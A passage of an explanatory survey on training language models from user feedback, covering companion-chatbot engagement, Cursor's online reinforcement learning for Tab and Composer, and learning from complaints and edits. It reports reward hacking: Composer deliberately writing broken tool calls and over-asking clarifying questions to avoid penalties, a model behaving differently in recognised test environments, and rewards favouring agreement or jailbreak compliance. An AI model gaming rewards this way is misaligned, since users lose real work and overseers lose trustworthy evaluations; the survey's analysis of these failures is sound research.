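Evidence from ordinary use is less conclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a similar product, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the characters more intensively at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and less time in person was associated with lower well-being. The associations were small, and having less company may lead people to use chatbots.

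Return visits may also be a poor way to tell good support from flattery. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, rewarding replies only for getting users to agree produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that the full reward did. Rewarding long user messages made simulated users express more distress. The company released a policy trained on the full reward, and in a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who returned after seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points. Users also expressed more insight and positive feeling. Higher engagement can therefore accompany signs of benefit, although Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether users' symptoms improved.

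Nie and colleagues report no measure of well-being, regret or time spent with other people, and they measured each version's effect on engagement for only a week. *Position* recounts the case of a user who talked to a chatbot for days, slept and ate less, and lost touch with reality. That user would count as a success by p(continue), breadth and depth. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a product and comparing the answer with how much they do spend. In the example above, the user wants 5 items and consumes 7.3. Measuring this gap would help a company tell whether users want longer conversations, but minimising it would be a poor goal, since people who never open the app have no gap.

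## Accepted and rejected code: Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in language models, and its developers train two of those models on how users respond to the code the models write. Programmers accept a suggestion or type something else, and later they keep the code or delete it. These reactions are as plentiful as replies to a chatbot, and they bear more directly on whether the model's work was useful. A September 2025 post by the company describes the method for Tab, which suggests the user's next edit, and a March 2026 post describes it for Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Both posts report the company's own results as percentage changes, without the underlying rates or margins of error.

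### A reward that makes silence worthwhile

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The user can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing as well as what to write.

One solution is a separate filter. In 2022, the rival assistant GitHub Copilot used a small model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, instead describe training Tab itself to hold back weak suggestions. Their simplified reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on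 average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.15. With a 10% chance, the expected reward is -0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing.

The same construction works for any threshold t. With a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, the average is

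(1 − t)p − t(1 − p) = p − t

Choosing t means deciding how many unwanted suggestions to tolerate for each useful one. At 25%, the model breaks even with three rejections for each acceptance, and at 50% with one. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, about a competing editor, reports that some users called a model "too aggressive" while others found the same model "not bold enough". Cognition therefore lets users adjust how aggressive the model is.

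The simplified reward also ignores the size of a suggestion. On average, one line with a 60% chance of acceptance earns 0.35 and ten lines with a 40% chance earn only 0.15, although the longer suggestion saves the user far more typing. GitHub had this problem with Copilot. According to *The road to better completions*, its early focus on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company began to count the characters that users accept and keep. GitHub then had the opposite problem when an early version trained by reinforcement learning padded its code with comments. Cursor's real reward takes size into account, but the company hasn't published the formula.

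### Why Tab needs a new version every two hours

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which estimates how to change the model's parameters so that the average reward rises. Write x for the state of the user's code and y for what the model does, which may be to show nothing. The best direction for a small change is

average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), over outputs y drawn from π

where r is the reward and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that would make y more likely. An accepted suggestion moves the parameters in that direction, and a rejected one moves them the opposite way, by a third as much under the simplified reward.

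The formula is correct only if the model being updated produced the outputs. Suppose Tab suggests a loop 90% of the time and a library function 10% of the time, and after an update it suggests each half the time. The old logs still contain nine loops for every function, so an average over them shows how to improve the old model rather than the current one. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects fresh reactions before the next update. Each such cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas Meta needed a year for 15 versions of its character model.

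The resulting Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. On these figures, the gain is fewer interruptions. It is unknown whether the accepted suggestions also became longer or better.

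Cognition notes that a developer can raise the acceptance rate by showing suggestions less often, and calls the extreme case a "Captain Obvious" model. It decided to keep how often its own model makes suggestions constant, and reports an average of 54% more characters per prediction at the same acceptance rate.

### What a press of the Tab key records

Definitions of a rejection vary. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source reproduction of Cursor's method that logs a rejection whenever the user makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass without pressing Tab. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts only pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor as cancellations, because these are more likely than continued typing to show frustration.

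Some people who keep typing after a suggestion appears are still using it. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, logged how 55 students in a first-year programming course used single-line suggestions. At least once during the session, 34 of them typed out a suggestion character by character instead of pressing Tab, which RLinf's rule would record as a rejection.

Acceptance is ambiguous too, because it depends partly on habit. If a developer accepts nearly everything, training on those acceptances rewards bad code as well as good. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted a larger share of past suggestions were more likely to accept the next one.

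Hutchison and colleagues tested this by inserting deliberately wrong suggestions, such as code that lowered a counter the student needed to raise. Students who pressed Tab more often accepted more of the wrong suggestions (a correlation of 0.73), but their programs passed about as many tests as other students' (−0.10). The first correlation is partly arithmetic, since anyone who accepts most suggestions will accept most of the wrong ones. Accepting most suggestions is still a problem for training, because each accepted error would give the model a reward of 0.75.

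Professionals may be more careful than students, but perhaps not by much. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers in *Tab, Tab, Bug* and found that 81.1% had noticed security problems in suggestions of this kind. Only 12.3% explicitly checked for them, and 32.0% admitted to skimming suggestions or rarely scrutinising them.

A model with a lower acceptance rate can be more useful. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers spent less time on tasks with the larger of two CodeLlama models but accepted 5% of its suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's. The difference in acceptance could be due to chance, but there was no sign that programmers accepted more from the model that saved them time. A slight delay before the larger model's suggestions appeared may have made programmers less likely to accept them.

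Programmers also soon delete much of the code they accept. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) reanalysed data from RealHumanEval and found that only 13.7% of accepted completions survived intact to the end of the task, while programmers discarded 62.2%. The losses seem smaller in everyday work. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers, who abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. The developers mostly kept a completion whole or removed it entirely. A reward based only on acceptance gives the model full credit for code that the user deletes a minute later.

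### Composer: does the edit last?

For Composer, Cursor looks at what happens after the agent edits the code. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define "Keep Rate" as the share of an agent's changes that are still in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message for signs of dissatisfaction. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied with the last edit, while one who pastes in an error report probably was not.

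*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, which also lowers the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

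In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that persisted rose by 2.28% and the measure of dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. These are modest improvements. If the changes are relative and 60% of edits persisted before, 61.4% would persist afterwards. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users regardless of code quality. Like OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, this test measured reactions close to those the training rewarded, so it is weak evidence that the code itself improved.

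### Two hacks that began in the logs

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Sometimes it writes a call that the software can't carry out. Cursor originally discarded those examples from the training data, and Composer learned to write broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

Discarding an example has the same effect on a policy gradient as giving it a reward of 0. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts less likely. Because probabilities sum to one, other outputs must become more likely, and a broken call is one of the few with no penalty. Broken calls can therefore become more common without ever earning a positive reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the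 data and scoring them as failures.

In the other hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for bad code if it made no edit. With the same invented scores, an edit with a 40% chance of success has an average reward of −0.2, compared with 0 for a question.

A reward of 0 for doing nothing is sensible for Tab, because nobody asked for a suggestion, but a Composer user has asked for work. Some requests are ambiguous and deserve a question, but Cursor's original reward did not penalise excessive questions, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward to stabilise the rate, though it has not said how. It could have added a small penalty for each question.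 With a penalty of 0.3, asking would have a higher expected reward than editing only when the edit had less than a 35% chance of success.

Meta's thumbs-up data had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions, because the feedback was delayed. Whether feedback encourages or discourages questions therefore depends on which message it is credited to. Users might often welcome more questions from coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of their prompts.

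### Code that stays because nobody checks it

Persistence is a better signal than acceptance because it excludes code that the user soon throws away. But code can also persist because nobody has read it. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit (a saved version of the project). The figure was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% in sessions where the developer and the agent both contributed.

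An automated scanner found that the vibe-coded commits also introduced more security vulnerabilities, with 0.47 per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for joint work and 0.12 for code that humans wrote alone. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate may reflect either better code or less scrutiny, and their data cannot separate the two. If less scrutiny explains part of the difference, rewarding a model when its code survives will favour changes that users are unlikely to inspect.

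Cursor's Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that appears a week later comes too late for that update. A short window still catches many failures, since Liang and colleagues found that most changes to accepted completions come soon after acceptance. Gradual damage is harder to catch. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor produced code faster for only two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30.3% and code complexity by 41.6%, and both increases lasted. The study measured the effect of adopting the editor, so it doesn't show that training on users' reactions caused these increases.

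Waiting longer would help, but long-term survival is difficult to measure. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines from 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses indicated that programmers modified code by the autonomous agent Devin sooner than human code. Only 3 did so once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. Cursor's measure has a similar weakness if it counts lines, because a user who drops one feature may delete thousands of them in a single decision.

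### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor argues that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users than in a simulation, but harder to get away with. In a simulated coding environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object, and their objections reveal each hack as a bug. Cursor also argues that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that models that imitate users introduce errors of their own.

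Another reason to train on real sessions is that the model may behave differently in fake ones. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes recognise a fake environment and tries tricks there that it doesn't use in production.

Cursor's examples only partly support the argument. Both hacks arose in training on real users, and the reward didn't penalise them because it left out the cases where the model was cheating. Engineers caught the excessive questions by watching the editing rate, which wasn't part of the reward. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", but a reward hack earns a higher reward without giving users what they want.

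Users are good at exposing failures that get in their way, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, but much worse at exposing a security hole in code that appears to work. A simulated environment with a vulnerability scanner could penalise such a hole every time. Cursor uses both kinds of feedback to train Composer, though it still relies mainly on simulated environments, and every version trained on users' reactions has to pass automated tests before release.

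Cursor expects its feedback to change as agents take on longer jobs and users return only every few hours. Each reaction will then concern a finished result instead of a single edit, which should make it more informative. But there will be fewer reactions to learn from, and it will be harder to tell which of the agent's many steps led to them.

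## What users write next

Cursor has a model read the programmer's next message for signs that the last edit went wrong, and developers can do the same with any chatbot conversation. In a written reply, users often explain what was wrong with an answer, which they cannot do by clicking a heart or deleting a line of code. The hard part is telling whether the user is judging the last answer or just continuing the conversation.

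### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats from the Chatbot Arena site. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the conversations and sorted them into five kinds:

- rephrasing, where the user makes the same request again in other words (37 cases)
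- asking for clarification, where the user wants something the answer should have included (24)
- correction, where the user points out an error and explains how to fix it (18)
- pointing out an error without correcting it (13)
- praise or thanks (9)

Suppose the owner of the wine-stained wool rug asks for help and the model recommends hydrogen peroxide. The user writes "No, it's wool, peroxide will bleach it", which is a correction. The model switches to diluted vinegar, and the user asks "How diluted?", which is a request for clarification. The model suggests equal parts vinegar and water, left on overnight. The user replies "That can't be right", which points out an error without correcting it, and the model shortens the time to ten minutes.

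The next message is "How do I get wine out of wool without vinegar?" The user may be rephrasing the question because the vinegar advice failed, or making a new request because they have no vinegar. If a developer counts a new request as a complaint, training will push the model away from a good answer. The last message, "Thanks, it's gone", is praise, but it doesn't show which answer worked.

Real conversations contain similar cases. One user told a model "I am interested to know how you work", received a general description, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Don-Yehiya and colleagues considered this a new question, but the language model they used to detect feedback labelled it a request for clarification. Only 58 of the 134 passages it marked as feedback matched the human labels. Human annotators also disagreed about what counted as feedback. When a second annotator repeated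 part of the work, Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Estimates of how common feedback is therefore depend heavily on the definition. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and classed 36% of follow-up messages as new attempts at a request that contained feedback. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, looked for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found them in 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Jin and colleagues' definition is very broad. In one of their examples, a user asked what wearing a hood signified in a particular world, then asked how different social classes there saw it. They count the second question as feedback because it reveals what the user cares about, but it could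 just be the next question.

### From a complaint to a preference pair

Shi and colleagues turned complaints into pairwise comparisons. If the rug conversation were in their data, GPT-4 would check each of the user's messages against nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error. It would flag "No, it's wool". The conversation before the peroxide answer would become the prompt, and the peroxide answer would become the rejected one. GPT-4 would then summarise what the user wanted, perhaps "a method that is safe for wool", and write a new answer guided by that summary and a reminder to keep the answer safe. The new answer would become the chosen one.

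This produced 20,281 pairs. Users rejected one answer in each pair but didn't judge the new one, so nobody knows whether they would have liked it. Satisfied users often leave without commenting, so the pairs mostly record what displeased the users who complained.

Training on the pairs improved three small open models. One of them, Microsoft's Phi 3, raised its win rate from 15.4% to 32.4% on ArenaHard, the set of difficult prompts described earlier. But most of this gain came from imitating GPT-4. Shi and colleagues also trained Phi 3 on 20,000 prompts from an existing dataset, and it reached 30.5%. For this control, GPT-4 wrote the answers and picked the better ones without any user feedback. Across the three models, the pairs built from complaints beat the control by 0.3 to 1.9 points. When each model wrote its own answers instead of learning from GPT-4's, the advantage was 1.4 to 6.9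 points. The two datasets also used different prompts, so even this advantage may not be due to the feedback.

A developer can also train a reward model on users' replies without writing new answers. *WildReward* (2026) reports that, on standard tests, reward models of 4 and 8 billion parameters trained this way matched or beat conventional ones, including some with 70 billion. The models trained on replies were particularly good at recognising correct answers, possibly because users complain about answers that are long and wrong.

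### Does the content of a complaint help?

In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' first training results, using answers that users had praised added only about three percentage points over using randomly chosen chats. They trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 8,400 praised answers, and GPT-4 preferred the result to the original model in 78% of comparisons. The original model had never learned to hold a conversation, and the same amount of training on random chats achieved 75%.

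Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) were more sceptical in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat by hand and found feedback in more than half of later user messages, very little of it praise. In the cases they examined, models refused less than 3% of the time, so refusals didn't explain the complaints.

They also found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In LMSYS-Chat-1M these prompts were also of lower quality, scoring 0.18 on a measure of qualities such as specificity and complexity, compared with 0.31 for random prompts. Many came from users trying to jailbreak the model, or trick it into giving an answer it should refuse, who praised it for playing along. A model trained on such praise would learn to comply with these attempts. In WildChat, however, praised prompts had the highest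 quality, 0.33 against 0.31, so the problem with praise depends partly on who uses the service.

These comparisons relied on a language model to find praise, and it often mislabelled other messages as praise. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, only 26% of the messages it marked as praise were correct. If the mislabelled messages were mostly ordinary ones, they diluted the contrast, and the prompts that people actually praised may differ from the average by more than these figures show.

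Liu and colleagues then tested whether it helps to know what a complaint was about. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints, either given the complaint as well or given only the prompt. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of these answers. They also tried training on the original answers with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The table gives the results for WildChat.

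| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, labelled by praise or complaint (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

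MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench uses real requests about five times as long. Showing GPT-4o mini the complaint helped both models on MT-Bench and hurt both on WildBench. With data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users already say explicitly what they want, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

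They also had a reward model compare the two kinds of new answer. When the model wasn't given the complaint, it preferred the answer written in response to the complaint only 19% of the time for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 9% for WildChat. Even when it was given the complaint, it preferred that answer only 48% and 44% of the time.

### Judges that miss the repair

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful and the evaluation is at fault. They argue that a judge that doesn't detect an error won't score a response higher for fixing it.

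To test this, they needed answers with known errors. They took answers to 500 difficult prompts from OpenAI's o3, a strong model, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash damage each answer in four ways: by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, Gemini removed the condition from a database command, so the command would delete all user accounts instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote a short complaint in the style of a hurried user.

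Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each damaged answer with and without the complaint. They did the same for 1,000 answers from real chats in which users had complained. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Separately, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint and chose the better one or called a tie.

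| | Repaired without feedback | Repaired with feedback | Judge chose the revision with feedback | The same, where only that revision made the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged answers, Gemini | 86% | 96% | 27% | 55% |
| Damaged answers, Qwen | 43–49% | 78–81% | 51% | 81% |
| Real chats, Gemini | 70% | 89% | 33% | 34% |
| Real chats, Qwen | 26% | 53% | 35% | 54% |

(The paper gives two slightly different sets of repair rates for Qwen on damaged answers.)

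Feedback raised the repair rate every time. Even the single word "wrong" raised it by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. But in real chats, when only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

The judge could detect the errors when nothing else had changed, choosing the original answer over its damaged copy 97–99% of the time. But a revision changes much more than the faulty line. Without feedback, the models made more of their changes to tone and layout, and the judge seems to have preferred the more polished answers and missed the remaining error. A later section covers other biases of model judges.

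Judges also do worse on errors that they could not have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the repaired answer 88% of the time if it could fix the error unaided, but 72% of the time if it needed the complaint to do so. A user who has run the code and seen it fail has information that the reviser and the judge lack.

The evidence from real chats is much weaker than the evidence from damaged answers. A damaged answer has a known error, and human and automatic checks of whether the revision fixed it agreed well (a kappa of 0.81). In real chats the kappa was only 0.24, so the automatic check is a poor guide to which revisions made a repair. The table suggests the same problem. When the comparison was restricted to cases where only the revision with feedback made the repair, the judge's preference for that revision doubled from 27% to 55% for Gemini's damaged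 answers, but only rose from 33% to 34% in real chats. Either the judge missed nearly all the repairs, or many of these cases were not real repairs. Nobody checked the judge's choices by hand, because the annotators found the answers too long and too varied to compare reliably.

The reply weakens Liu and colleagues' comparison of new answers, in which the reward model was often not given the complaint. It does less to explain their training results. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and training on complaints raised most MT-Bench scores but lowered every WildBench score, a pattern that a general bias against feedback would not produce. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained no models in this study, though they expect the same bias to affect training experiments.

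Shi and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4, as a judge, often failed to favour the answers written to suit users' wishes. When they gave it a checklist summarising those wishes, it chose GPT-4's tailored answers more than 70% of the time. The checklist gives the judge the missing information, but the test is partly circular because GPT-4 had written those answers to fit the same summary.

### Rewriting answers and rewarding by user history

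Jin and colleagues train on users' messages in two ways. When a user complains, the model revises its earlier answer using the complaint, and the revision and the original form a DPO pair. Many requests have no follow-up. For these, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores them using a persona, a short description of the user's tastes that a language model writes from the user's past messages. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

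They started from Llama 3.1 8B and tested the results on later conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original one, taking the user's persona into account. When the tested models also received the personas, the untrained model won 31.3% of comparisons. Training on revisions raised this to 54.9%, and training on the persona-based scores to 52.5%. Ten human participants also preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 73% and 74% of comparisons, although they were judging answers to other people's requests.

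Much of the improvement didn't depend on the content of the complaints. When the model rewrote its answers without seeing the complaints, it still reached 47.3%, achieving about two thirds of the total gain. With a reward model that ignored personas, it reached 48.4%. On ArenaHard, which doesn't judge answers by a particular user's preferences, scores with and without personas were nearly the same (64.3 and 64.4).

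The revisions also needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any revision that the reward model scored below the original, along with other pairs that looked poor. Without these filters, the gain shrank from more than 20 points to 2.5. They take this as a sign of how noisy users' messages are, which is surely part of the explanation. But filtering with a reward model that isn't given the user's complaint may also discard good revisions. When the complaint was hidden, the reward model that Liu and colleagues used scored answers written with the complaint above the originals in only 61% of cases from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 46% from WildChat, compared with 89% and 84% when it was shown.

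Reasoning tasks have known answers, which avoids the problem of judging. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems and simulated a user who pointed to the first wrong step without correcting it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. They did not report results for revisions made without this hint, so its contribution is unknown.

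### Learning in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares how likely the model was to write each word of its answer with how likely it would have been if it had already seen the user's next message. The method needs neither a reward model nor a second answer.

For example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "YES" or "NO". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains: "I said YES or NO only." The complaint goes into the prompt as a hint, and the model reads its old answer again. "YES" is still a likely start, but the rest of the sentence has become unlikely. For the i-th token y_i, the training signal is

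A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and y_<i is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 60% originally and 5% with the complaint in view. Its signal is log(0.05/0.60), or −2.5, and training makes the comma less likely. If "YES" itself goes from 70% to 75%, its signal is only +0.07. In the policy-gradient formula used for Cursor's Tab, this number takes the place of the reward, with a separate value for each token.

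The method also partly solves the problem of new requests. If the user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27 × 4?", the second message doesn't change how the model would have written the email, so the signals are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. The rug owner's question about vinegar is harder to handle, because the hint would make the model less likely to suggest vinegar whether the vinegar had failed or the owner had run out of it.

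Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 of the WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected, and on 14,000 chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, difficult prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
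| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but consistent for the selected conversations. Scores rose by about one point each on IFEval, which a program can check, and MMLU-Pro, which has known answers, so the dispute over judges doesn't affect these results. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on ArenaHard's difficult prompts. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate ChatGPT's answers in the logs, its AlpacaEval 2 score halved, from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from copying those answers.

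ChatGPT's answers were off-policy data for Qwen, so these results may understate what a company could achieve with its own model's conversations. The company would also have to deal with users who try to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish these users' messages from honest corrections.

### Corrections for everyone and wishes of one person

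A user who asks for a pasta recipe and gets one with cheese might reply that it should be vegan. The complaint is reasonable, but a model that learned from it to give everyone vegan recipes would be worse for most people. Before testing real chats, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether acting on each complaint would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. It classified 47.9% of the complaints this way. A human annotator checked 165 of the classifications and agreed with 86% of them.

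Slightly more than half of the complaints were therefore matters of taste or personal circumstances. Such wishes often conflict. According to Jin and colleagues' personas, 36% of a sample of 5,000 WildChat users wanted concise answers and 50% wanted expansive ones. If a developer trains one shared model on all their complaints, "too long" and "more detail, please" will partly cancel out, and whichever group complains more will have more influence.

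Some complaints can be read as evidence about one user or about a fault that any user would object to. One WildChat user asked for a 2,000-word essay, received about 9,400 characters, and wrote "i said 2000 + word". Jin and colleagues treat this as a clue to how this user talks about length. But 9,400 characters is only about 1,500 words, so the essay was too short for anyone who asked for 2,000.

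If the model reads a user's persona only when answering that user, a vegan can get vegan recipes while everyone else's stay the same. In Jin and colleagues' test, rewarding answers by persona also helped the model suit individual users. When the model had no persona in its prompt, o3 judged its answers a better fit than ChatGPT's 61.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the model trained on generic rewards.

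The alternative is to train a separate copy of the model for each user. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on replies from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, its answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and it adapted again when the user's tastes were reversed after 250 exchanges. However, Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the results, and it was instructed to comment only on its assigned preferences. Real users change the subject, complain about several things at once and often say nothing when they are pleased. Errors can also accumulate when a model is updated after every exchange (see the section on repeated training).

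## Edits, copying, mouse movement and gaze

A user who dislikes the wording of a draft email may fix it and send it without replying to the model. People also copy answers into documents, scroll through them or stop reading halfway. They do all this without saying what was good or bad about the answer. Edits come closest to such a comment because they show which words the user replaced.

### Learning from an edited email

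Suppose Ana asks a model for a message telling her colleague Sam that a meeting has moved. The model writes, "Dear Sam, I hope you are well. The meeting has moved to 3 p.m. on Thursday. Kind regards, Ana." She changes this to "Hi Sam, the meeting has moved to 3 p.m. on Thursday. Ana."

A developer could train the model to imitate Ana's version, but her version may not be ideal. For example, she may not have bothered to mention the new room. Coactive learning assumes only that the edited text is better than the draft. Shivaswamy and Joachims, in *Coactive Learning*, developed the idea for systems such as search engines, which can infer a slightly better ranking from users' clicks. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, applied it to language models. Their method would turn Ana's edit into a pairwise comparison,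 with her email as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one, and train the model on it with DPO.

They describe how informative an edit is with a fraction α:

R(edited) − R(draft) ≥ α · ( R(best possible) − R(draft) )

Here R is the value the user places on a text. If Ana would give the draft 4 out of 10, her own version 6 and the best possible email 9, her edits have closed two of the five points between the draft and the best email, so α is 0.4. Tucker and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the model's answers fall short of the best ones on average. The limit is proportional to 1/α, so it doubles if users' edits close half as much of the gap.

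Tucker and colleagues tested the method without real users. An expert model, already trained to match the desired preferences, wrote several answers, and the one that narrowly beat the draft served as the edit. After training on these edits, the policy's summaries beat the original model's 67% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. When the policy was trained instead on the simulated user's choices between two of its own answers, it won 56% of the time. For general requests, it won 59% of the time with edits and 54% with choices. Part of this advantage probably comes from the expert's writing, which contains phrasings that the policy would rarely produce itself. Real edits offer the same benefit only if users write better than the model.

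The method also worked when many edits were wrong. In one version of the test, the share of edits that made the draft worse rose to over 35% for summaries and over 45% for general requests, yet the win rates hardly changed. But these errors were milder than a careless user's. They occurred when the expert failed to improve on the draft and the simulation used the expert's best attempt anyway, which was probably only slightly worse.

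### Describing a user's taste in words

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, change the model's prompt rather than its parameters. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a user's edits follow from a preference that can be described in words. It measures editing effort as the smallest number of tokens the user has to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. The aim is to keep this total low across all of a user's requests. If we count words instead of tokens and ignore punctuation and capitals, Ana's edit comes to 8, because she replaced one word and deleted seven.

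Their method, CIPHER, learns the description by asking a language model to explain Ana's edit. It stores the explanation (perhaps "informal, brief, no pleasantries") with the request. When Ana next wants an email, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier requests, has the language model merge their descriptions, and adds the result to the prompt. If she then changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the merged description with the new request.

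Ana could read and correct these descriptions, which she can't do with a model's parameters. Gao and colleagues also argue that training a separate model for each user would be expensive and could invalidate earlier safety tests.

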